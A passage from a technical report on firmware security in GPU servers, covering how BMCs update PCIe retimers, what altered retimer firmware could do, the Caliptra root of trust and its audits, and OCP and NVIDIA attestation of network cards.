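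Besides handling reports and alarms, the firmware affects how the retimer sends and receives data. An update from Lenovo (2024) changed a retimer's microcode and its transmitter and receiver settings to improve performance at 32 billion transfers a second. The BMC can read a running retimer's temperature, firmware version and loading status over I2C, as Chou documents for one Astera chip in *Kernel driver pt5161l*. Chou also notes that the chip's datasheet is not public, which makes independent research harder.

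On Meta's Harma board, the BMC updates the retimer's firmware without the retimer's help. OpenBMC's update program sets a switch that connects the EEPROM to the BMC, then writes the new file directly to the EEPROM. In a test, it replaced version 1.31.23 with 2.8.19 in 46 seconds. Because the retimer does not install the update, altered retimer firmware cannot falsely report that a clean replacement was installed, as altered firmware could on a network card that installs its own updates. But a compromised BMC could write altered firmware to the EEPROM, and only a check by the retimer when it loads the file would stop that firmware from running.

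Operators also update retimers on finished servers through the BMC:

- **DGX H100:** For the motherboard tray, the operator names a retimer in a short settings file and runs NVIDIA's update tool with the BMC's address and password. NVIDIA's *Updating the PCIe Retimers on the Motherboard Tray* shows an update that takes nine seconds, after which the operator has to activate the new firmware.
- **Supermicro's eight-GPU H100 server:** Supermicro's tool can update many servers from a list of BMC addresses if they share a username and password. The retimers need separate commands from the GPUs. Seven of them take one command and the retimer for the sixth GPU takes another, because the firmware is "mixed". A verifier may therefore need more than one reference value for the retimers on a single GPU board.
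- **Lenovo retimer cards:** The operator uploads a file to the BMC over Redfish, according to Lenovo's *BMC shall provide Retimer card firmware update*.

GPU and retimer firmware can depend on each other. Supermicro tells owners of some H100 servers to install a particular GPU firmware release together with its matching retimer release before upgrading to anything newer. A signed measurement from the GPU would confirm only the GPU firmware.

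An attacker with BMC access could use the same tools to install altered firmware on a whole row of servers if neither the BMC nor the retimer rejected it.

### What altered retimer firmware could do

No one appears to have publicly demonstrated an attack through altered retimer firmware. But every bit on the link passes through the retimer, so it could prevent the link from forming, drop it at a chosen moment or make it train at a lower speed. Slowing the link from 32 to 8 billion transfers a second would leave the GPU with a quarter of its PCIe bandwidth, and an operator could easily mistake this for a bad connector. Data moving between a GPU and the processors crosses these retimers, but NVLink traffic between GPUs does not.

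Altered firmware might also corrupt data. Retimers can have a legitimate function that does this. Microchip's *XpressConnect™ PCIe® Gen 6 and CXL™ Retimer Family* lists "real-time error injection" among its debugging features. Random errors would mostly slow the link down, because PCIe packets carry a checksum and the receiver requests another copy of a damaged packet. To change data unnoticed, the retimer would have to recalculate the checksum. This requires no secret key, so the difficulty is doing it fast enough to keep up with the link.

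A 16-lane PCIe 5.0 link carries about 64 gigabytes a second in each direction. If the retimer's microcontroller ran at 500 megahertz, it would have to process 128 bytes per clock cycle to inspect the traffic in one direction, but a small microcontroller typically handles four or eight. Firmware therefore could not read or rewrite the traffic as it passes without dedicated circuits in the chip that can search for a pattern, store a packet or replace one.

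Such circuits may exist in some form. Astera Labs' *Aries PCIe® Smart Retimers* lists built-in protocol analysis and a link history but does not specify whether the chip can store packet contents or only events such as errors and speed changes. In other designs, the data may bypass most of the chip's logic. Broadcom's *5-nm 8-Lane PCIe Gen6 and CXL 3.1 Retimer* describes an option that reduces delay by sending data straight from the receiving circuits to the transmitting circuits.

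A retimer that captured data would also need a way to send it out. It could use the management bus if another compromised component, such as the BMC, collected the data. I2C commonly runs at 400,000 bits a second and uses nine bits to send each byte. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key would take about a millisecond to send, but a terabyte of model weights would take at least 260 days. Stealing a key is therefore much more plausible than copying everything on the link, provided that the chip can find the key in the traffic.

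The most serious possibility is a forged DMA request. The IOMMU identifies a device by a number in its packets. If a retimer inserted a write request with the GPU's number, the IOMMU would let the request reach any memory that the operating system had opened to the GPU. But PCIe packets on each link also carry sequence numbers. After inserting one packet, the retimer would have to renumber every later packet, recalculate its checksum, and correct the replies travelling the other way. Ordinary retimers don't need circuits that do this, so the attack may be impossible on them.

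PCIe link encryption (Integrity and Data Encryption, or IDE) would prevent a retimer without the keys from reading packet contents or changing them unnoticed. However, IDE would not measure the retimer's firmware, and the retimer could still slow the link, cut it or observe when traffic passes.

### What retimer makers document about security

Astera Labs is the most important retimer maker for current GPU servers. A server with a PCIe 5.0 retimer most likely has one of its Aries chips, according to ServeTheHome's *Astera Labs Fires Back at Broadcom with Aries 6 Retimer*. Astera's product page for the Aries family describes monitoring and updates in the field but doesn't list secure boot or attestation.

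Astera recommends secure boot for retimers in general. In *Securing Connectivity Starts at Power-On*, Chhodavdia, a technologist at the company, argues that retimers need it even though they appear transparent to traffic, because their firmware and settings affect the stability of the link. Chhodavdia also warns that signing only the main firmware is not enough, because an attacker may be able to get around the signature by changing an unsigned configuration file. The article does not state which Aries models check signatures, or whether any of them check their configuration.

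Chhodavdia recommends adding measurement and attestation as a chip's firmware gains more control, and applies this to switches and fabric controllers rather than retimers. This priority is reasonable because a switch chooses where packets go. But secure boot alone would not prove to an operator which signed release each retimer was running.

Microchip's April 2026 product summary for its PCIe 6.0 retimer lists secure boot and "advanced security using Caliptra 2.0". The retimer can keep its firmware in external flash or an EEPROM, so secure boot would matter if someone rewrote that memory. The summary does not explain how a verifier would obtain measurements from the chip, or whether they would include the settings that a BMC can change while the retimer is running.

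Broadcom's documents are less clear about its retimers. Broadcom's *Data Center Server Security* describes a future in which a server's root of trust attests the other components, and gives I/O controllers and PCIe switches as examples. This does not establish that the same applies to the company's retimers.

The server makers' documents do not settle the question either. Supermicro lists its BMC, BIOS and CPLD firmware as signed, but does not list its retimer firmware. NVIDIA's list of networking devices that support SPDM includes no retimers or CPLDs. The DGX H100 uses PCIe 5.0, so Microchip's PCIe 6.0 features are not evidence about the retimers in that system. A DGX H100 owner would have to ask NVIDIA or Astera whether the installed retimer model checks its firmware at every start, and whether that check includes the configuration.

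## How far Caliptra can reach

Microchip's retimer with Caliptra is an early example of a small controller with a built-in root of trust, which could let the controller attest for itself. Caliptra is an open-source design for a block of circuits that a chip maker copies into a larger chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project in 2022, as Bryankel (2025) of Microsoft writes in *Caliptra 2.1*. The CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation group for open-source chip design, publishes the code and specifications.

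The block has its own small processor, read-only memory (ROM), cryptographic circuits and protected key storage. The chip around it, the host chip, can send it requests but cannot read its secret keys. Under CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification, version 2.1, chip makers are expected to use the circuits and firmware unmodified. Outside reviewers can then study one design instead of a different proprietary one in every chip.

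### From a device secret to a signed report

Caliptra uses DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a Trusted Computing Group method in which a chip derives its keys from a secret and the code it runs. In Caliptra's simpler "passive" mode, a chip starts as follows.

1. The power comes on, and Caliptra's ROM and the host chip's ROM both begin to run.
2. Caliptra's hardware decrypts a secret that is unique to the chip and stored in fuses. It derives the chip's first identity key from the secret, then erases the decrypted copy. The manufacturer certified the matching public key in the factory.
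3. Caliptra's ROM derives a second identity key, which also depends on random bits that the owner can burn into spare fuses. An attacker who copied the factory secret before delivery cannot derive this key.
4. The host chip hands over Caliptra's firmware. The ROM checks the manufacturer's signature and the owner's, and it normally rejects versions older than a minimum recorded in fuses.
5. The ROM hashes the first part of that firmware, derives a new key from the hash and certifies it with the second identity key. The first part then does the same for the rest.
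6. The host chip hashes its own firmware one stage at a time and deposits each hash in Caliptra before running the stage.
7. A verifier sends a nonce, and Caliptra signs it with a key whose certificate contains the measurements.

The derivation in step 5 ties each key to the code. In simplified form,

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, Hash(F₁) || security state)

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, Hash(F₂))

HMAC is a hash that also takes a secret key. F₁ and F₂ are the two parts of the firmware, s₀ is the secret behind the second identity key, and the security state includes whether debugging access is open. If an attacker with a stolen signing key installs an altered second part, F₂′, the chip derives a different secret, s₂′, and F₁ writes Hash(F₂′) into the new key's certificate. F₁ never passes on s₁, so F₂′ can't compute the genuine key or certify a false one.

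Caliptra can also replace its second part while the machine is running. Suppose version B has a serious flaw, and one chip moves from version A to B to C while another moves directly from A to C. Both now run C, but the flaw in B might have let an attacker tamper with data that C still uses. Caliptra keeps a register that it can only extend, as in a TPM, alongside the hash of the current version. The two chips end with different values in that register, and a log shows which one ran B. Caliptra can keep similar histories for the host chip's other firmware, provided the host chip reports each change. Such a history would suit a power supply that installs updates without a power cycle.

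### The host chip has to submit its own code and settings

Caliptra hashes its own firmware, but in passive mode it does not search the rest of the chip for code to measure. The specification requires the host chip to submit any security-sensitive code or configuration, and the chip's designers decide in practice what that includes. A retimer could submit its main program and leave out the file that configures its transmitters. Its report would have a valid signature and a correct hash of the main program, but would not cover the transmitter settings.

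Settings can also change after start-up. A regulator would have to submit a new measurement after every PMBus command that changed its voltage.

The host chip could also submit a false hash. CHIPS Alliance lists this attack in its threat table but leaves the countermeasures column blank. Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues (2023), who audited the project for the security firm NCC Group, explain the underlying problem in *Caliptra Security Assessment*. In passive mode, another part of the host chip has to load Caliptra's firmware, and Caliptra cannot verify what that part is running. They conclude that this loader, not Caliptra, is the real root of measurement.

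If the loader is in ROM, an attacker cannot change it after the chip leaves the factory, so relying on it may be reasonable. But the chip maker wrote that ROM, and outsiders may never have reviewed it. Two chips with identical copies of Caliptra can therefore differ in how trustworthy they are.

Until its main firmware is running, Caliptra can also hold only eight measurements from the host chip. A chip that exceeds this limit must turn off attestation until its next cold reset.

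### What the 2.x Subsystem adds

Version 2.0 introduced an optional larger design, the Caliptra Subsystem. It adds a second processor, the Manufacturer Control Unit, which runs the chip maker's own firmware. It also adds standard circuits for managing fuses and for receiving firmware from outside the chip.

In this mode Caliptra controls which firmware may run, as well as recording it. It first loads and checks its own firmware. Next it loads a signed manifest, a list that includes the expected hashes of the chip's other firmware. It then loads the control unit's firmware, which must match the manifest. The control unit fetches the remaining files. Caliptra compares each file with the manifest and, if it matches, sets a "go" signal for the processor that will run it.

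This partly answers the auditors' objection, because Caliptra now reads its firmware directly from the interface. But the control unit's ROM, which the chip maker supplies, still runs first. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK*, this ROM submits its own measurement to Caliptra. The chip maker also has to wire the other processors so that none can start before receiving its "go" signal, and that wiring is outside the standard design. A buyer would need evidence from the chip maker about both the ROM and the wiring.

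The Subsystem can serve several pieces of silicon in one package. It does not automatically cover separate chips on the board, such as the regulator that powers a GPU.

### Streaming boot

With streaming boot, the BMC or a similar component sends a chip its firmware every time the chip starts, over I3C, a faster successor to the I2C bus. The firmware arrives in pieces of up to 256 bytes. Caliptra collects them in working memory and checks the complete file before running it.

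A chip that starts this way may need no flash for its firmware. That removes the place where altered firmware could survive a power cycle, which was the main danger with network cards that carry their own flash. A compromised BMC could still withhold the firmware or send an old signed version. Caliptra would reject the old version only if someone had raised the minimum version in the fuses and the chip maker had left that check on.

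Retimers are good candidates. On Meta's Harma board, the BMC already writes the retimer's firmware into an EEPROM, so sending the firmware directly to the retimer would be a modest change if the chip supported it.

The method works much less well for a power-sequencing CPLD. The CPLD has to enable the BMC's regulators before the BMC can send anything, so it needs its own configuration to start with. The same is true of those regulators and the power supplies.

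### Versions up to 2.2

The dates for versions 1.0 to 2.0 come from CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a presentation with a roadmap. CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced the hardware design for version 2.1 on October 15, 2025.

| Version | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | February 2024 | Identity, measurement and attestation |
| 1.1 | September 2024 | Faster signature checks |
| 2.0 | April 2025 | Subsystem, streaming boot, signatures that resist quantum computers |
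| 2.1 | October 2025 | Quantum-resistant key exchange, key management for encrypted drives |
| 2.2 | Unclear | Streaming boot over USB 2.0, wider testing of the hardware design |

CHIPS Alliance's undated page *Caliptra releases* lists no version after 2.1. In August, CHIPS Alliance (2026) advertised conference talks on the features of version 2.2, but the announcement does not show whether the 2.2 design was finished.

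These dates are for the design. Chips that contain it come later, because a manufacturer still has to integrate the block, test the chip and produce it. A finished chip also keeps the version it was made with, since a firmware update can't add the Subsystem.

### What auditors found

Kisliakov and colleagues audited the ROM and firmware in August and September 2023, before the release of Caliptra 1.0. Two consultants spent 30 person-days on the audit. They reported 26 findings: two high-risk, five medium, six low and thirteen informational. The developers fixed 25 and accepted the risk of the other, an informational finding.

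One high-risk flaw involved a hashing circuit that Caliptra shared with the host chip. By using the circuit at the right moment, a malicious host chip could make Caliptra verify a clean firmware file and then run a malicious one. The other was in the code that manages keys for different parts of the chip. A request from one part could change the key that another part used to sign, so an attestation reply might contain a certificate for the wrong key.

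The auditors praised the choice of Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, and found only one low-impact memory corruption bug. But the code had hundreds of blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust relaxes its checks, and the auditors did not have time to review them all.

The auditors were less satisfied with the defences against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip's power or clock so that it skips an instruction or misreads a value. Caliptra's software added random delays and checked that important functions had run, but it did not protect every critical function or guard against misread values. The auditors recommended adding sensors to the hardware. Fault injection normally requires physical access, but PMFault showed that software can sometimes control a processor's voltage through its regulator. A remote attacker might therefore be able to use an unmeasured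 regulator to attack the root of trust it powers. This is an inference, and the attack would require much more precise timing than the undervolting in PMFault.

Later reviews covered more of the design. According to the project's 2025 presentation, audits under S.A.F.E., the Open Compute Project's security review programme, had covered the hardware design, ROM and firmware. The security company IOActive (2026) describes its assessment as ongoing. Caspia Technologies (2026) ran its analysis tool on more than 300,000 lines of the hardware design and reported 10 critical and over 50 high-priority findings. Caspia described only one type of finding, which could make fault injection easier, and it was promoting the tool at the time. The findings justify further checking but are not proof of 60 working attacks.

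Two flaws disclosed in 2026 are better documented, and both affect the Subsystem:

- **June:** An error in Caliptra's firmware allowed an attacker to bypass its check of the control unit's firmware during a live update. Lutra Security's *MCU Firmware Update Authentication Bypass on Caliptra Core* (2026) gives it a severity of 7.2 out of 10 and lists versions 2.0.2 and 2.1.1 as unaffected.
- **August:** An attacker who already controlled the control unit could change Caliptra's firmware after the ROM had verified it but before the ROM loaded it. The vulnerability database OSV records the flaw, in ROM versions 2.1.0 to 2.1.1, as *Caliptra Update-Reset Secure-Boot Bypass via Attacker-Chosen AXI Staging Address (TOCTOU)* (2026).

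The August flaw is more serious for attestation, because Caliptra would keep reporting the hash of the original firmware while running the altered version. It also requires memory that both the control unit and Caliptra can reach and that the chip maker has left unprotected. On a chip with version 2.1.0 of both the ROM and the firmware, the June flaw might give an attacker the control that the August flaw requires.

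Manufacturers can fix the June flaw with new firmware. The August flaw is in ROM, so a corrected design helps only chips not yet made. Existing chips would need another defence, such as blocking access to the unprotected memory.

### Which controllers could carry the block

The 2.1 specification includes power supplies and CPLDs in its scope, along with BMCs, memory modules and drives. A DGX H100 has 20 parts with only a version string, and this scope covers eight of them, the six power supplies and two CPLDs. The specification does not name retimers or voltage regulators, although its list ends in "etc."

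The stated scope is what the developers want to cover. The same specification gives "critical priority" to devices that can handle users' data in plain text and "top priority" to CPUs. A regulator never handles user data, so it would come late in this order even though it can corrupt a processor's calculations. The project's presentation lists only CPUs, GPUs and SSDs as example targets.

Size is a major obstacle for the cheapest chips. The developers expect Caliptra to take up less than one square millimetre of a large chip. Bryankel gives the complete Subsystem as 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62 percent of which perform cryptography or store and move keys. The area depends on how densely a factory can pack gates:

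area = number of gates / gates per square millimetre

A modern process might fit 10 million gates into a square millimetre, so the Subsystem's logic would need about 0.16 square millimetres. Manufacturers often make regulators on older processes that tolerate higher voltages. At 100,000 gates per square millimetre, a rough figure for a 180-nanometre process, the same logic would need about 16 square millimetres, which could be larger than the rest of the regulator. Even without the Subsystem's extra parts, the cryptography and key circuits alone would need about 10 square millimetres. These estimates exclude memory. In passive mode, the buffer for exchanging data with the host chip is 128 kilobytes, which is more memory than many small microcontrollers have in total.

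The manufacturer also has to give every chip a secret and certify its identity key. A company that makes server processors can spread the cost of a secure signing system over expensive chips, but even a few extra seconds on the production line could matter for a regulator that sells for a few dollars.

These obstacles affect the controllers differently:

- **Retimers** are the easiest of the small parts to equip. They need a fast modern process to handle PCIe signals, and Microchip has already chosen Caliptra for one.
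- **Power supplies** cost enough to absorb another chip. An M-CRPS supply can have up to four microcontrollers, so one with Caliptra could in principle measure the others, provided that it could read their memory directly.
- **CPLDs** would need Caliptra as fixed circuits beside the programmable logic. Developers do run Caliptra on large FPGAs for testing, but a root of trust loaded that way is part of a rewritable configuration. Thrangrycat exploited the same weakness in Cisco's routers.
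- **Voltage regulators** are the least likely to carry it, because of their size and price.

None of this helps servers already in use. A DGX H100 can gain Caliptra in its retimers only if someone replaces them, and a compatible replacement may not exist. If a chip maker takes two years to turn the October 2025 design into a product and operators keep servers for five years, a server bought just before the new chip arrives would still be running in 2032.

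### Products that contain Caliptra

Evidence about products is thin. Bryankel reports "broad adoption" and Caspia Technologies "widespread use", but neither names a product.

Axiado sells two server control chips, the AX3000 and AX2000, that contain Caliptra. Customers can configure these chips to bypass Caliptra and use Axiado's own root of trust, so a server with one of them does not necessarily use Caliptra.

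Antmicro's *Caliptra* lists ASPEED, Nuvoton and Marvell among the project's community. ASPEED and Nuvoton make BMC chips, so their involvement could eventually put Caliptra into the BMC, which updates most of the other controllers. The analyst firm ABI Research describes Marvell and Nuvoton only as "implied adopters". It also notes that NVIDIA is a founder of the project but has its own root of trust for each family of its GPUs and DPUs. A buyer therefore cannot assume that an NVIDIA chip contains Caliptra.

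Microchip's PCIe 6.0 retimer is the clearest case of a small controller with Caliptra, but a product summary does not show whether any server on sale uses it. None of the other products above is a regulator, CPLD or power-supply controller, though one with Caliptra may exist.

A buyer can ask for proof that a product uses Caliptra. According to Keysight's *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness*, manufacturers must complete a trademark audit before making that claim. The buyer would still need to know which version of Caliptra the chip contains, whether Caliptra is in passive or Subsystem mode, and which code and settings the host chip submits.

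### Smaller roots of trust: DICE and MARS

A chip can use DICE without Caliptra. It needs a secret, a small ROM that hashes the rewritable firmware, and a lock that hides the secret before that firmware starts. The ROM performs a calculation like the one for s₁ above and passes on only the result. A microcontroller can do the cryptography in software, so it does not need Caliptra's large accelerators.

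The M-CRPS specification already requires a similar boot-time measurement in power supplies. But creating and certifying a key in software could take a small processor a noticeable fraction of a second, while a voltage regulator may have to supply power within milliseconds. Fixed circuits could supply a safe default voltage in the meantime.

The key depends on the firmware, so a verifier has to accept a new certificate after every legitimate update, although the chip can issue the certificate automatically.

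The Trusted Computing Group designed MARS (Measurement and Attestation Roots) for chips too small for a TPM. It keeps a few of a TPM's features: registers that firmware can only extend, keys derived from a device secret, and a command that signs the register values together with a nonce. The signing key can stay the same after a firmware update because the update changes the register values instead.

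MARS allows a chip to authenticate its report with a shared secret key instead of a public-key signature, which can make the circuit much smaller. A compact SHA-256 hashing circuit needs roughly 10,000 to 20,000 gates, or 0.1 to 0.2 square millimetres on the older process in the estimate above. The registers and control logic would add to that, but the total could still be far below 16 square millimetres. MARS may also suit a regulator with no processor, since fixed circuits could hash its settings.

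Because the key is shared, anyone who can check the regulator's report can also forge one, so a cloud provider could not safely give the key to its tenants. A shared key also does not fit the usual SPDM exchange, which relies on certificates. A nearby chip with a stronger root of trust could hold the key, check the report and include the result in its own signed measurements. The verifier would then have to trust both that chip and the regulator.

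Like Caliptra, DICE and MARS have to be built into a chip by its manufacturer. They could bring attestation to future controllers that are too small for Caliptra, but neither can make an existing regulator with open settings produce reliable evidence.

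## How far OCP attestation can reach

Caliptra, DICE and MARS let a chip produce evidence about its own firmware. A platform or an outside verifier still has to collect that evidence, judge it, and decide what to do with a chip that fails or does not respond. The Open Compute Project (OCP) publishes specifications for this work.

### The platform root of trust and its components

The Open Compute Project's *OCP Security Announces Version 1.0 Specs for Root of Trust* describes roots of trust at two levels. Each peripheral, such as a network card or a drive, has one that verifies the peripheral's firmware at start-up. The server's main one, the platform root of trust, verifies the boot firmware and then requests signed measurements from every peripheral. It compares these measurements with a policy, and OCP considers the server secure once every device has passed.

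The model therefore assumes that every device has a root of trust. NIST calls devices that are too simple to have one "symbiont devices", and many regulators and CPLDs are in this category. For these, the 2021 draft by Andersen and Edery contains only a "TODO" note with NIST's definition.

The detailed rules are in Palmer (2023), in *Attestation of System Components v1.1*, with contributors from Google, Intel, Microsoft and other companies. The main requirements for a device are:

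- It must have an unchangeable hardware root of trust, a unique identity key and a certificate for that key.
- It must run only signed firmware that it has verified.
- It must sign its replies to challenges, which SPDM itself leaves optional.
- Unchangeable code must measure the first rewritable code before running it, and each stage must then measure the next.
- The measurements must include everything that affects the device's security, including configuration. They must leave out settings that change without affecting security.
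- Software alone must not be able to reset the measurements while the system they describe keeps running.

Palmer advises designers to avoid separate reset and power signals. This would remove the line used in the CPLD attack described earlier, in which an altered CPLD resets a TPM separately from the processor.

The platform finds the devices, runs the SPDM exchange with each one, and then admits, repairs, isolates or disables each device. It can do this while holding the PCIe bus in reset. A device should be able to report its capabilities within 15 seconds of receiving power, even if its PCIe connection is not yet working. Some devices cannot respond that early, so the specification also lets the whole server start normally and join production service only after the checks. Before the checks finish, a network card with altered firmware could be using DMA.

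### Where version 1.1 stops

Attesters do not verify one another. If a drive connects through a PCIe switch, the switch may relay the drive's messages, but the platform's verifier checks them, so a compromised switch cannot approve an altered drive. The disadvantage is that a large chip is not automatically required to report on the small controllers around it.

The specification also leaves the contents of an attester out of scope, though it suggests natural boundaries such as a whole PCIe card or a drive. A card that holds a network chip, a flash chip and several regulators can therefore count as a single attester. The rule to measure "everything that affects the security" of the device might cover a regulator on the card, but the manufacturer decides how to apply it. The manufacturer must also supply a statement of how the product conforms, so a buyer can ask whether it mentions the regulators.

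Operators decide how to handle errors, expired certificates, and devices that cannot attest. Comparing the devices with a list of expected parts and measurements is optional. Palmer lists a valid certificate chain and a business relationship with the vendor among the common grounds for trusting a device. A platform that relied only on these would confirm who made a card but not which firmware it runs.

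An operator cannot refuse every device that does not attest, because in a DGX H100 that would mean refusing the 20 parts with only a version string, including all six power supplies.

### The 2026 redraft and the token profile

OCP has moved the specification to GitHub. In January 2026, Fabrizio Damato of AMD proposed a revision there in *Addressing Note on Attestation of System Components* (posted as fdamato, 2026). It is unclear whether the project has adopted it.

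Under the proposal, a device would return its evidence as a signed token, either through a new GET_EAT command or in SPDM measurement block 0xFD. Version 1.1 puts the token in block 0xF0 on some devices, so a verifier written for that version might look in the wrong place.

The redraft also allows a device to report stored measurements, whereas version 1.1 requires it to compute them afresh on request. One reviewer called recomputing them "an anti-pattern", probably because the running firmware may have to do it, and an attacker may already control that firmware. A stored hash avoids this weakness if unchangeable code recorded it before the firmware started, but it cannot show what has changed since.

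The Open Compute Project's *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token*, version 1.0, defines the token's format. Each token contains a nonce, the attester's debugging status, a format identifier, and the measurements. A single token must describe every "target environment" the attester is responsible for. A target environment is what the attester measures, as distinct from the code that does the measuring. The profile recommends covering each environment's firmware, hardware settings such as fuses, and security settings such as memory encryption.

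The profile does not require a target environment to be inside the chip that signs the token, so a BMC's root of trust could list a nearby regulator or CPLD. But it does not define who is responsible for which parts. If no manufacturer makes a chip responsible for the regulator, a token can omit the regulator and still conform.

### What one chip can prove about another

A chip can attest to a neighbouring chip by signing a measurement of it. NVIDIA's ERoTs already do this for the parts they guard. According to NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish*, BlueField cards use two such arrangements. A security controller inside the main chip holds measurements for the Arm processors and the network section, while a separate ERoT covers the card's own BMC.

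Suppose chip B signs a message stating that controller C has firmware with hash h. The signature proves only that someone used B's key to sign that statement. To conclude that C is running the firmware, a verifier also needs to know that:

1. B's own firmware is genuine.
2. B obtained h without relying on C's firmware.
3. C is running the same data that B read.
4. Nobody has changed it since.

How B obtains the value makes a large difference, even though the signed reports could look identical.

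| How the larger chip gets the value | Possible example | What the report can establish |
|---|---|---|
| It controls every read from the controller's flash | A BMC behind a guard chip | Which firmware the controller loaded |
| It sends the firmware at every start | A retimer with no storage of its own | Which firmware it sent |
| It reads the stored configuration through the programming port | A CPLD | What was in storage at that moment |
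| It reads settings over PMBus | A regulator with no rewritable program | The settings at that moment |
| It repeats a value from the controller's own firmware | A power supply's version number | Only that the supply returned this value |

A regulator with fixed circuits is a fairly good candidate for vouching. The larger chip could read its voltage limits, calibration values and write locks, then include them in a token. To falsify the reading, an attacker would have to replace the regulator or interfere with the bus. But an attacker could lower the voltage after one reading and restore it before the next, so vouching suits stored limits and locks better than the live voltage. If the regulator has a rewritable program, that program may generate the replies, so the reading is much weaker evidence.

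A CPLD is harder to cover because a lock may prevent reading its configuration, and a recently updated configuration may not be in use yet. The designer could make the CPLD reload after each update, but that would interrupt the signals it controls.

Xilinx's *SPDM Attestation* describes AMD's Alveo MA35D, an accelerator card whose management controller returns hashes for five programs. Four of these run on two other chips, so even a small controller can report hashes for firmware on other chips. The controller reports two stored copies of each program, or ten images in all. However, it supports neither signatures nor challenges, so a compromised BMC could replace the hashes on their way to an outside verifier. All five programs are unmeasured by the definition used here, and none of them is regulator firmware.

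The token profile does not require the first condition to be met. The signing key can come from a DICE chain that identifies the attester's own code, but the profile also allows a verifier to trust that code for other reasons. A verifier that accepts a regulator's hash should therefore also require evidence about the chip that reported it.

Bundling evidence avoids this dependence for components that have their own keys. *Composite Platform Attestation* (Sun, 2026), an Internet-Draft from September, describes a format in which a lead attester packages other components' evidence, including their signed SPDM measurements. The verifier can still check each component's signature, so the lead attester cannot forge the contents. A voltage regulator without a key still needs another chip to measure it.

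### ConnectX-7 and BlueField-3 as a worked case

NVIDIA's ConnectX-7 network card became measurable in stages. According to NVIDIA (2023), firmware 28.33.4030 could return the card's certificates over SPDM, but the challenge and measurement commands did not yet work. A later release had a fault in the signature on the measurements, which NVIDIA fixed in version 28.38.1002 (NVIDIA, *Networking ConnectX-7 Firmware Release Notes*).

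Firmware updates could add these functions because the card already had a hardware root of trust. In production, NVIDIA stores a device certificate in the card's write-protected memory. Each time the card starts, the root of trust and other protected code create three more certificates, which contain hashes of the firmware and hardware configuration. The card signs its measurements with the last certificate's key.

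Starting with the 28.38 releases, ConnectX-7 reports five hashes. Four cover successive parts of the firmware, and the other covers fuses and straps (connections that select a chip's options at start-up). The documented measurements for ConnectX-7 and two related products are as follows.

| Device | Has published reference values | Has no published reference values |
|---|---|---|
| ConnectX-7 | Four firmware hashes | Fuses and straps |
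| BlueField-3 | Firmware for the security controller, network section and Arm processors | Security configuration and counters that block old firmware |
| ConnectX-9 | Firmware, four firmware-configuration hashes and debugging status | Hardware configuration and minimum firmware versions |

NVIDIA distributes these values through an online service and also publishes the ConnectX values with its firmware releases. IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API* shows an entry for one ConnectX-7 model running firmware 28.39.4082. The verifier has to select the entry for the right model and release. It also needs its own list of acceptable releases, because a card that matches an old entry could be running genuine firmware with a known flaw.

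NVIDIA's reference files omit the ConnectX-7 entry labeled "IC Security Parameters", although NVIDIA describes the files as containing only measurements that affect security. This may be because the values differ from card to card, as they do for BlueField-3's security settings. An owner can record the entry's hash when a card arrives and check later reports against it. NVIDIA also offers, on request, a reference value for a combined hash of the ConnectX-7's hardware configuration and first rewritable code.

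NVIDIA says this attestation follows OCP guidelines and uses SPDM 1.1. Version 1.1 of the OCP guidelines requires SPDM 1.2 or later from devices that support SPDM, so a buyer can't assume that "OCP guidelines" means full conformance.

The published hashes cover only the network chip. NVIDIA's measurement table for ConnectX-7 has no entry for a voltage regulator on the card, so the card can attest correctly even though its regulator is not measured.

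### Does correct attestation mean that only known firmware is running?

An operator might reason that every component attested correctly, so the server runs only known firmware. This conclusion depends on five premises:

1. Every relevant controller has an attester.
2. The attester measures what the controller really runs.
3. The measurements include settings.
4. Trustworthy reference values exist for all of this.
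5. The platform notices parts that return no evidence and refuses them.

The GB200's switch tray contradicts the first premise, because its five ERoTs and its TPM can all return correct evidence while its CPLD returns none. One could defend the argument by counting only controllers that can harm the workload. This would reasonably exclude a part whose worst failure is an obvious shutdown, but not a CPLD that controls resets or a regulator that can cause wrong calculations, as PMFault showed. The operator could instead limit the conclusion to the named chips that attested.

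The second premise fails if malicious code enters memory after the measurement, as in the network-card attack by Duflot's team. The OCP specification requires a device to signal a reset or other change of state, and the platform must then repeat the attestation, but an attacker who exploits a running program may not trigger that signal. Restarting the device and measuring it again works better, provided the restart clears its memory. The new measurement gives evidence about the firmware at start-up but does not rule out another attack after that.

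An operator can also misunderstand what a measurement covers. *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* describes a case in which a developer loaded a modified NVIDIA kernel module on the host and verification of the GPU's report still passed. This is one user's experience, and it does not show that the GPU returned a false measurement, because measuring the host's drivers is the job of the TPM and the operating system. But an operator who took "driver" in the GPU's report to mean the host's module would have wrongly concluded that the module was unmodified.

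Settings are difficult because a fixed hash cannot cover those that have to change, such as a regulator's voltage. The token profile lets an attester report a raw value with a mask that selects the bits to compare:

reported value AND mask = reference value AND mask

Suppose the reference value is 00000003 in hexadecimal and the mask is 000000FF. The verifier compares only the last two digits, so it accepts a report of 5A000003 and rejects 5A000001. If those digits held a regulator's write locks and the others held its current voltage, the verifier could detect an open lock without rejecting normal voltage changes. The method works only if the manufacturer chooses the right bits, since the verifier ignores changes to all the others.

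Attestation covers settings better on newer products than on older ones. ConnectX-9 reports separate hashes for NVIDIA's firmware configuration and the equipment maker's, all with reference values. The table for ConnectX-7 has no comparable entries, so comparing its hashes between tenants could miss a changed setting.

On the fourth premise, NVIDIA advises verifiers to ignore ERoT measurements that have no published reference value. This avoids false alarms from serial numbers and build dates, but leaves the operator with no check on those entries. Entries with reference values can also fail for harmless reasons. After an update, the ERoT's two stored copies of the firmware differ for a few minutes until background copying finishes, and NVIDIA's reference values apply only when they match. A verifier should repeat the check after a short wait, because routinely dismissing such failures could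 lead it to dismiss a real change.

Where the maker publishes no reference hashes, an operator can also compare the hashes from many identical parts. If 999 cards of one model and version return the same firmware hash and one returns another, that card needs investigation. The comparison would not expose an attacker who altered every card before delivery, and it doesn't work for parts that return no hash.

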